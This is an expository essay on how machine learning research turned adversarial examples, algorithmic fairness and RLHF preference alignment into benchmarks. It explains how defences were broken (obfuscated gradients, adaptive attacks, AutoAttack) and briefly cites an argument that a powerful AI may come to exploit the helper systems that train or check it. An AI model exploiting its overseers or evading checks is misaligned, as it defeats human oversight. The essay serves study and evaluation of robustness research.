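# How machine learning research absorbed safety concerns: adversarial examples, fairness and preference alignment compared

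## Three research booms and what it means to absorb a concern

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Since 2014, three worries about how such programs behave have grown into large research subjects in the field. After 2014 researchers took up adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. After 2016 they took up fairness, the comparison of a model's decisions and errors across social groups. After 2022 they took up preference alignment, the training of language models on human or AI judgements of which of two answers is better. Each was a boom, meaning a rapid, lasting rise in the number of academic papers on one problem. Different people raised these worries, and they had different harms in mind.

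### Ostriches, courts and chatbots

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described a flaw in deep neural networks, which had recently become the best models for recognising images. They took a picture that a network labelled correctly and used optimisation to find a tiny change to its pixels that would make the network give a different label of their choosing. The altered picture looked the same as the original to a person. The network labelled every picture in one altered set an ostrich. Random noise was much less effective than these designed changes. The network still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right under noise that made them hardly readable, but far fainter designed changes fooled it every time. Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data.

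The team named these pictures adversarial examples. They worried that a network with excellent test results could still have blind spots that the test missed. They treated this as a puzzle about generalisation, the ability of a model to handle inputs that were absent from its training data. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made the sharper claim that classifiers with excellent test scores are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the right answer. Concern about attackers grew at the same time and soon dominated much of the writing. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) cited some seventy papers that treated resistance to small changes as a form of security in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the 2013 one.

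The fairness boom owes a good deal to journalism. On 23 May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation into COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe that American courts use to predict who will commit another crime. COMPAS gave each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. The reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for later offences. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants with no new offence within two years, 45 per cent of black defendants had a medium or high score, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score, against 28 per cent of black defendants.

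US Attorney General Eric Holder warned before ProPublica did that risk scores used in the courts might "exacerbate unwarranted and unjust disparities", and he asked the body that sets federal sentencing guidelines to study them. Research on fair tests and fair hiring is much older. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace it to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but the number of machine learning papers in their survey rises clearly in 2016 and 2017. A set of course notes, *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*, credits ProPublica with speeding up the research because its message was simple and its data public. The timing fits, but Caton and Haas also mention pressure from governments, campaigners and European data protection law, so the article was probably one of several causes.

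Language models learn to predict the next word of text from the web, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Preference alignment started from this mismatch. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) warned in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that large language models make up facts, produce toxic text or ignore the request, and that making them bigger does not fix this. Their remedy at OpenAI was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked model outputs. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward in further training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. They called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times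 its size.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same year. It said in the announcement that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection (quoted in Lambert 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Lambert, who built an RLHF team shortly afterwards, writes that early in 2023 much of the interest in post-training, the stage after a model's main training on web text, was in RLHF.

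A paper in any of these areas may have a safety framing, which is a statement, usually in the introduction, that the work matters because it prevents harm from AI. This framing fits defences against attackers and methods for making chatbots less toxic, but it fits fairness only in a broad sense. A defendant who stays in jail because of a faulty score has been harmed by AI, but fairness researchers mostly wrote about discrimination, bias and justice rather than safety, and drew on civil rights law.

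Risk-focused research is narrower still and addresses severe or catastrophic harm from AI, such as loss of human control, deception by models or large-scale misuse. Of the three booms, only preference alignment came partly from people with this concern. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from human choices between pairs of video clips a second or two long. With about an hour of this feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. Their introduction connects the work to concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and cites writers on AI risk such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. It also gives an ordinary engineering motive, which is that many useful tasks have goals that are hard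 to specify, and solving this problem would let machine learning be used for more of them.

Risk-focused researchers took an existing technique, learning from human ratings or preferences, gave it a further purpose and scaled it up. Christiano and colleagues list about a dozen earlier papers on it. Lambert begins its history with TAMER, a method in which a person scored an agent's actions as it learned, and says researchers used such methods to train agents before anyone proposed them as a way to study alignment. Research on adversarial examples and fairness had no comparable group of risk-focused researchers at its start.

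### From a worry to a score

A field absorbs a concern by recasting it as a problem that its existing methods, datasets and reviewers can handle. In machine learning, that problem is usually a benchmark, which lets people rank papers by a numerical score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks a benchmark into four components: a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset with a standard split between training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the metric is the share of digits a model reads correctly.

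Researchers did not always work this way. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with senior members of the language-processing community, who recalled a time when a few US institutions dominated, everybody knew everybody, and the American defence research agency DARPA paid for work without asking for deliverables. Researchers showed off their systems in demonstrations, and one interviewee described the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the community was growing fast. Some interviewees saw them as a way to track progress once the community was too large to rely on personal acquaintance. If they are right, a field can absorb a concern without bad faith and with hardly any decision, because thousands of researchers who don't know each other need a way to compare their work on it, and they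 already use scores for that.

Sociologists of science have studied the drawbacks of this habit. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analysis to trace how AI research came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models. They argue that this concentration produced remarkable achievements but held back work on explainability, ethical harms and environmental efficiency. Part of their explanation is individual researchers' incentives: when high-status publication depends on a record score, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods" (quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Most sciences evaluate work more loosely. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts AI with fields where peer review and citation let agreement emerge gradually across several values at once.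 In such a field, a concern with several sides can survive without anyone having to choose one side to measure.

A score for safety or fairness is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, examine a related substitution, in which researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general AI. They call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, add that the datasets behind benchmark competitions often result from arbitrary processes and fail to capture the breadth of the task. Both critiques concern benchmarks for ability, but they apply more strongly to concerns about harm, because harm depends on who uses a system and on whom, and a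 fixed dataset contains neither.

However, anyone who wants a concern solved has some reason to want it turned into a benchmark. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have locked the test data away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet and competed over it for years, and the deep learning advances of the 2010s came out of that competition.

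Absorption can change the motive researchers state, the quantity they measure and the use others make of their results. InstructGPT illustrates how these can change independently. Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted language models to do what users intend, and placed the work in a longer research programme concerned with future AI systems. They mainly measured how often their own contractors preferred one model's output to another's. They acknowledged that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Within the year, the same methods were used in ChatGPT, which no one could have predicted from the motive or the measurement.

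### Four tests

Four questions can be put to each boom:

1. Is there a fixed formal objective?
2. Is there shared data with a score?
3. Is evaluation cheap?
4. Can the score rise while the worry stays untouched?

An objective is formal when somebody can write it in symbols or code precisely enough for independent groups to agree on whether a method meets it. Papers do not always state their objective explicitly. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on adversarial examples and had to infer the rules for the attacker from the evaluation sections of many of them. Nearly all used the same rules: the attacker receives an ordinary image and may change it by no more than a set distance. A field can therefore have a fixed objective in practice before anyone has argued for it. Fairness research, by contrast, has many candidate objectives. Caton and Haas catalogue many fairness criteria, which are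 mathematical conditions that compare a model's decisions or errors across groups, and report that there is no clear guidance on which is best.

Shared data lets outsiders join in. After ProPublica matched risk scores used in court to criminal records and published the data, researchers without access to the courts could compute error rates by race and try to improve on them. InstructGPT began with much less shared data. Its main test used prompts from OpenAI's customers and judgements by OpenAI's contractors, which a university group could hardly replicate, although the team also reported results on public datasets for truthfulness and toxicity.

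The time and money a test requires determine how many groups can compete and how often they can try. ProPublica's reporters had to file a records request, download around 80,000 criminal records and match them by name and date of birth. Everyone who reused the finished table avoided that work. When people judge the results, the time and money required also shape the method. Christiano and colleagues trained a model to predict human choices because asking people for every reward would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, and acknowledged that this hides disagreement between contractors.

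A formal objective, shared data and quick scoring make it easy to publish on a concern, but they don't show whether the papers reduce it. Any proxy can diverge from its target in principle, so a useful answer to the last question has to name a concrete way this happens. InstructGPT's preference score, for example, did not reflect its results on social bias, one of the failings that Ouyang and colleagues had set out to reduce. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85 per cent of the time, but the team found no significant improvement on two public datasets for social bias.

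Some score gains mean even less because they are noise, so researchers have to establish that a gain is real before asking whether it tracks the concern. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge research by its ideas, cites evidence that chance variation between training runs can exceed a reported gain and that the choice of test set often decides which method wins.

### Two hard cases

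Gilmer and colleagues thought they had found more than fifty papers whose introductions were all about safety but whose experiments measured something else. The papers cited security as the reason for defending a model against small changes to an image. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product, service or system where an attacker would need a change that no human could detect, and found no compelling example. People who stream pirated boxing matches do try to fool the software that looks for copyrighted video, but they can make obvious changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers do not mind.

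Defence papers often gave the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so slightly that only self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that this attacker has no reason to be subtle, since he can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. Wind also knocks signs down, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. They saw no obvious benefit in a classifier that resists tiny pixel changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

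By the definition above, this is a fairly complete instance of absorption. The security motive stayed in place while the measured objective moved away from it. Anyone who sorted the papers by their introductions would count every one as security work. The critics limited their criticism to papers with a security motive and acknowledged that there are other good reasons to study small changes.

*Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a post on a forum for AI alignment researchers, distinguishes unsolved research problems from real-world threats. An unsolved research problem is worth attention because current methods fail at it and nobody fully knows why. A real-world threat requires somebody with a goal, the means to pursue it and no easier route. According to the post, machine learning experts usually know which of the two they are dealing with, while journalists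 and policy people often miss the difference. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* makes the same distinction using an altered photograph of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. The speaker says this attack is no real threat but points to something fundamental about all machine learning models.

Research problems and threats call for different evidence of success. Progress on a research problem is an explanation, or a method that works where earlier ones failed, and a simplified setting helps by isolating the difficulty. Progress against a threat means fewer successful attacks on something people use. When researchers justify a paper by the threat but evaluate it on the research problem, better results look like added security. The other two booms also mix research problems with practical ones. COMPAS was already in use on defendants when ProPublica examined it,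 so fairness research started from a documented harm and took on mathematical problems later. Ouyang and colleagues were fixing failures in a commercial product, and hoped this would be practice for a research problem about systems that did not yet exist. They conceded that their approach does not directly address the difficulties that arise only with superhuman systems.

In the reverse case, risk-focused researchers use a result from a paper that had no safety motive. The 2013 discovery of adversarial examples fits this almost exactly, since Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what neural networks learn. Years later, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* used the research that followed to make an argument about advanced AI. It argues that most schemes for aligning a powerful system rely on helper systems to train or check the main one. If machine learning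 systems are exploitable by default, the helpers are too, and the main system may come to exploit them. The argument depends on how general the flaw is, since errors in image classifiers matter here only if the helpers share the weakness. The paper also cites the modest progress of the adversarial robustness field, after years of attention and a run of failed defences, as a reason for concern.

Whether a paper is framed as safety research is poor evidence of whether it is relevant to severe risks. Finding out how a result is used requires tracing the later work that builds on it, which may take years to appear.

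### Recruitment or diversion

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether absorption is good for the concern. On one view, it helps because a benchmark attracts researchers who had no interest in the original worry and gives them concrete work they can start soon. They can also correct mistakes quickly. Ouyang and colleagues defended their work on present-day models by pointing to its "clear empirical feedback loop", which work on hypothetical future systems lacks. Some of the researchers a benchmark attracts may go on to harder versions of the problem, and methods they built for the easy version may carry over.

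On the other reading, absorption diverts research from the whole concern to the part that can be scored. Reviewers reward work on that part, and the other parts lose students and money. Koch and Peterson describe the same mechanism in image recognition. Calling the work safety research can make the problem worse, because outsiders who see thousands of papers under that label may conclude that the concern is being dealt with.

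The disagreement depends largely on what the researchers would have done otherwise. Work on a concern diverts effort only if it takes people, money or attention that would have gone to the neglected part. A computer vision student who spends three years on defences against altered images, and would otherwise have spent them on a slightly better image classifier, takes nothing away from the concern, whatever the defences are worth. Diversion is a more serious possibility for preference alignment than for adversarial examples, at least for severe risks, because some of the people who built RLHF were already worried about those risks and could have worked on something else. For fairness, the relevant people are the scholars of law and discrimination whose subject machine learning researchers took up. Their earlier debates, as Caton and Haas recount, had ended without agreement on whether anyone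 can or should quantify fairness.

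## Adversarial examples and the norm-bounded score

Most research on adversarial examples is about one mathematical problem, in which an attacker may change an image only within a fixed limit and a defender tries to build a classifier that still labels it correctly. Researchers can state this problem exactly and score solutions automatically, and thousands of papers rely on it. Progress has been slow, and Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the problem, has said that it does not model real attacks.

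### The formal problem

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Researchers usually scale these 3,072 numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a small change to each number. Researchers measure the size of all the changes together with a norm, and limit the attack by requiring the norm to stay within a budget, written ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, so the attacker may change every value in the picture, but none by more than about 3 per cent of the range from darkest to brightest.

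The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do. In the usual threat model the attacker wants any wrong label and knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this a white-box attack. The defender's task is to choose weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

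The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The attacker adds a change δ to the image x, and the classifier f produces an output for the changed image. The loss L grows as this output moves away from the correct label y. The "max" means that the attacker chooses the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The symbol 𝔼 averages this loss over images and their labels, and the "min" means that the defender chooses the weights that make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the "max". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as parts of this single problem.

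Small changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image "horse" if the total is above zero. Suppose also that the weights have an average size of 0.05, ignoring their signs. An attacker can lower the total by subtracting 8/255 from every value with a positive weight and adding 8/255 to every value with a negative one, which changes no pixel visibly. Together these changes lower the total by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.05, or about 4.8. If the total is treated as log-odds, as it is in many classifiers, that is enough to cut the predicted probability of a horse from 92 per cent to 8 per cent.

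Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.05 and the attacker chose the sign of each change by coin toss, the total would typically move by about 0.09. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise so much less effective than designed changes. An attacker can also shift the total further on a larger image, because the designed shift grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same.

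*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* hypothesised that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Its attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and trimming any change that exceeds the budget.

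Adversarial training follows the formula almost literally. At each step, the program attacks the current classifier and then adjusts the weights so that the altered images get their correct labels. This only approximates the formula, because the attack finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one. How well the defence works depends heavily on the quality of the attack. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls that early versions trained with a fast attack resisted that attack but failed against others that used more computation. The defence in the 2017 paper was trained against projected gradient descent and survived years of attempts to break it.

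### Defences that hid the gradient

The natural score for a defence is its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves every case quickly. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the share of images still labelled correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the classifier on more images, so a high score can result from a weak attack as well as from a strong defence.

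Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that defences often seemed robust because the attacks used to test them were inadequate. They re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences depended on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning that they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but left the adversarial examples in place. Some did this with a processing step that has no usable derivative, some with randomness, and others with a computation so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or blew up.

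Attackers can get around each of these. Many processing steps clean up an image but leave it nearly the same, so the attacker can run the step as normal and compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If it uses a very long computation, a change of variables often avoids the part that disrupts the gradient. With these methods, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0 and 9 per cent, with four at 0. The seventh kept 55 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both relied on adversarial training, and they kept 47 and 15 per cent.

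The original authors could have caught much of this. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the whole image, so an attack that still fails some of the time must be a bad attack. A result is just as suspicious if an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier does better than one who knows everything about it. Gilmer and colleagues found several papers with anomalies of this kind and recommended this comparison as a basic check.

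Defenders responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke them all. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Most of the defences added no robustness.

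Nicholas Carlini worked on both re-evaluations and later warned alignment researchers about this history. He had expected to find clear improvement, but in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) he writes that the defences failed in the same way as the ones from 2018, although their authors had argued at length that they did not. He blames a shortage of expert reviewers, as each major conference receives fifty to a hundred defence papers. He also blames authors' incentives, because someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

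Most benchmarks, such as a dataset of labelled photographs, are equally hard for everyone who uses them. The difficulty of a defence's test depends on the attack used, and for years the researchers who proposed a defence also ran the attack, though they had the most reason to want it to fail.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks to use in place of ones chosen by the defender. It has no settings to adjust. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses no gradients, so hiding gradients does not help a defence against it. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed.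 Croce and Hein tested more than fifty classifiers from 35 papers and found lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench, which followed later that year, is a public leaderboard with AutoAttack as its standard test. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, and others cover ℓ2 changes and larger datasets. The organisers run the test themselves instead of relying on authors' figures. Entries may not behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because AutoAttack gives unreliable results in these cases. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these restrictions could bias the leaderboard, but thought a reliable score more important than an open competition. The decision was reasonable, since most defences that break these rules had only looked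 robust, but it also meant that ideas could compete only if the available test suited them.

A month before AutoAttack appeared, Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack to suit each defence from reusable parts. Of the 24 defences tested, it did about as well as AutoAttack on 14 and clearly better on 10, where it found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples. These results partly support Tramèr and colleagues, because AutoAttack, a fixed test, had overstated the robustness of those 10 defences, but they also show that some automation is possible.

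RobustBench deals with this by accepting outside attacks and listing the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. In 2024 a method called MeanSparse added an extra operation to the leading classifier and scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. An attack using the 2018 technique for bypassing awkward processing steps cut this to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the classifier's score without the added operation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28 per cent as the best model's robust accuracy.

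### A slowing record

The RobustBench leaderboard currently lists 73.71 per cent as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table shows the record for each year in which it rose, using the date of each paper and its accuracy after any correction from outside attacks.

| Year | Best robust accuracy (%) | Same model's accuracy on unaltered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04 | 87.14 |
| 2019 | 59.53 | 89.69 |
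| 2020 | 65.87 | 91.10 |
| 2021 | 66.56 | 92.23 |
| 2023 | 71.07 | 93.27 |
| 2024 | 73.71 | 93.68 |

A classifier with no defence correctly labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered images and 0 per cent of attacked ones, so adversarial training clearly helps. But the record accuracy on attacked images rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by less than 8 over the next four years. The leading model of 2024 was still first in mid-2026, according to the rankings in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

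Much of the later progress came from scale. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the record holders of 2023 added 50 million artificial ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the 2024 record with 300 million, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained classifiers of many sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted curves to predict how robust accuracy would improve with larger models and more and better data. The curves level off near 90 per cent. They estimate that matching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. Their record model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

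Bartoldson and colleagues also tested people on the altered images that had fooled their best model. Human performance levelled off near 90 per cent too, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. One image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. The benchmark is based on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows, which is false for these images. The human study was small, so the figure of a tenth is rough, but they cite earlier evidence that images made by attacking a robust network are more likely to fool people. If that holds in general, the score becomes less valid as classifiers improve, and a perfect score would require giving some images labels that people reject.

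Making a model robust also tends to lower its ordinary accuracy, which papers rarely make clear. Bunzel compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with undefended ones. On unaltered images, the defended models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, which gets 99.5 per cent right. Some of that gap exists because the defended models use older designs. Compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design, they were 7.6 points less accurate on average.

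### The toy-game argument

In July 2018, a few months after the first large re-evaluation, Gilmer and colleagues published their critique, which argued that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Besides the altered stop sign, they examined the other threats that papers used as motivation, and found that a sensible attacker would ignore the papers' rules in each case. A malware writer can change the code in any way that keeps it working, and has no reason to stay close to an existing program. A driver who wants to defeat a traffic camera can use a spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate, which also works if a person reviews the picture. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition checkpoint with human guards needs a disguise that also fools the guards.

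The budget does not match what people can see. If an attacker shifts a whole picture sideways by one pixel, hardly anybody will notice, but for most pictures this is a large change under all the usual norms. The rules also forbid many other subtle changes.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. The 2024 record holder for robustness misclassifies about one unaltered CIFAR-10 image in sixteen, compared with one in two hundred for the best undefended model.

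Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this part of the argument, and the paper includes his dissent. He thought that the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method easily finds an error in most undefended networks, however rare such errors are among all possible images. On this view, the right defence depends on how often attackers appear. For one pair of models on ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the defended model was the better choice only if at least 7.1 per cent of its inputs came from an attacker using the standard rules. This threshold is more useful than either accuracy alone, but it still assumes that the attacker stays within the budget.

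Goodfellow and his co-authors on the 2014 paper used the small-change rule to create a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, not to describe attackers. They hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. As Goodfellow explains in his 2018 lecture, testing a classifier on strange images requires correct labels, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If a new image is close enough to one with a known label, researchers can reuse that label. The budget marks how far an image can change before this becomes unsafe, and ideally it would be as large as possible. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the point is to keep changes imperceptible.

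The rule began as a way to label new examples without annotating them by hand, but many later papers treated it as a model of a stealthy attacker. Gilmer and colleagues asked authors who claim a security benefit to start from a real system and a plausible attacker. They praised an earlier paper on spam filters for addressing a trick spammers were actually using, which was to deliberately misspell the words that filters look for.

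### Two defences of the toy problem

The usual reply is that a toy problem is informative if nobody can solve it. Goodfellow himself made this case, calling the norm-bounded game the fruit fly of the field and worth studying for "its clarity and difficulty". If classifiers fail on tiny changes to small pictures, there is little reason to expect them to withstand an attacker who has more freedom. Bartoldson and colleagues draw a wider conclusion from the lack of a strong defence on CIFAR-10, which they find concerning because it suggests that making much larger general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

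This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the research was pointless. It gives less support to the papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised, because it justifies the work by the failure of defences, while those papers claimed that their defences succeeded. The inference to larger models is also uncertain, because part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the mislabelled images that Bartoldson and colleagues found. Still, 74 per cent is far below the human level of about 90 per cent that they report.

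The other defence of the score is that it also applies to accidental changes, such as camera noise and image compression. If no change within the budget can alter a label, then no accidental change of that size can either. This reasoning is sound but has limited use. AutoAttack can find a harmful change but cannot prove that none exists, so a RobustBench score is not a guarantee. Certified defences do come with a proof, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the best-known kind usually covers only changes too small to see and needs a lot of extra computation.

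Random changes within the budget seldom caused errors, as the linear example suggests. Accidents such as fog, blur or a fallen sign matter more, and they lie well outside the budget. RobustBench ranks models separately on natural corruptions like these, using average rather than worst-case performance. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small norm-bounded changes as "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness, which seems about right.

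### The size of the boom

Researchers kept publishing papers on adversarial examples despite this criticism. Carlini's public list of these papers had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation. By 1 September 2026, Waseda's continuation had added 2,806 more, or about 56 a week.

The two numbers are not strictly comparable. The Waseda group trained a classifier on the words in Carlini's entries, and its page lists every new paper scoring 40 per cent or higher. In tests the classifier separated listed papers from others very well, but the threshold is low and the subject has changed. The entries for August 2026 include many papers on poisoning training data and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. Another entry is about detecting machine-written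 text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. The sum of the two totals is therefore not a count of papers on the norm-bounded problem. The Waseda page does show that research on attacks of some kind was still appearing quickly two years after the CIFAR-10 record last changed.

### The four tests applied

This boom has the clearest formal objective of the three. Once the norm and the budget are fixed, the min–max formula leaves nothing to interpretation, but it does not cover every adversarial example. In slides for a talk on their re-evaluation, Athalye and colleagues compared two definitions of an adversarial example. They marked the broad one, an input crafted to fool a network, as correct but hard to formalise, and the narrow one, a misclassified input within distance ε of a given image, as incomplete but easy to formalise. The field could rank papers only on the narrow definition.

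The data and the score have always been public, but for several years the scores meant little because each group chose its own attack. AutoAttack and RobustBench largely fixed that. Researchers can also download many of the leading models and try new attacks on them, so false results are easier to catch than they were in 2018.

Researchers can easily get a robustness score to publish. Two lines of code run the RobustBench test on a new model, and no human has to label anything. Finding out whether a defence really works seems to take far more effort: Carlini and his colleagues spent two months on thirteen defences. Training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each step of adversarial training take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A group with few computers will therefore struggle to train a top-scoring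 model, even though it can easily enter one.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that the score can rise while the safety concern remains. They tested the 2017 paper's defence, the strongest for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. When they changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, and left the digit easy to read, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0 per cent. An even cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, with no knowledge of the classifier, and typically found an error within six tries.

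Goodfellow reported in 2018, under the heading "Disappointing outcome of toy game", that the best results came from training directly on the quantity in the benchmark, and that these defences did not work outside the perturbation budget. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists the failure to transfer between threat models as a limitation of adversarial training.

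## Fairness and the choice of statistical criteria

Researchers on adversarial examples mostly worked on one mathematical problem and argued later about whether it was the right one, whereas fairness researchers disagreed about the problem from the start. Within a year of ProPublica's article on COMPAS, software that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, two papers had proved that several reasonable definitions of a fair score contradict one another. Over the next few years, hundreds of papers described how to meet one definition or another, and many tested their methods on the same three datasets.

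### Three definitions of a fair score

Suppose a court tool gives each defendant a risk score S and flags everyone above a cut-off. Ŷ = 1 means the tool flags a defendant, Y = 1 means the defendant later reoffends, and A is the defendant's group, a or b. The vertical bar in the formulas below means "among people for whom".

Demographic parity means that the tool flags the same share of each group:

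$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

The outcome Y does not appear here, so it makes no difference who actually reoffends. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks the criterion suits hiring and university admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but finds it difficult to motivate for predicting crime. It also rules out a perfectly accurate tool whenever the groups reoffend at different rates, as Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) point out in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*

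Equalised odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, compares people who turn out the same way:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

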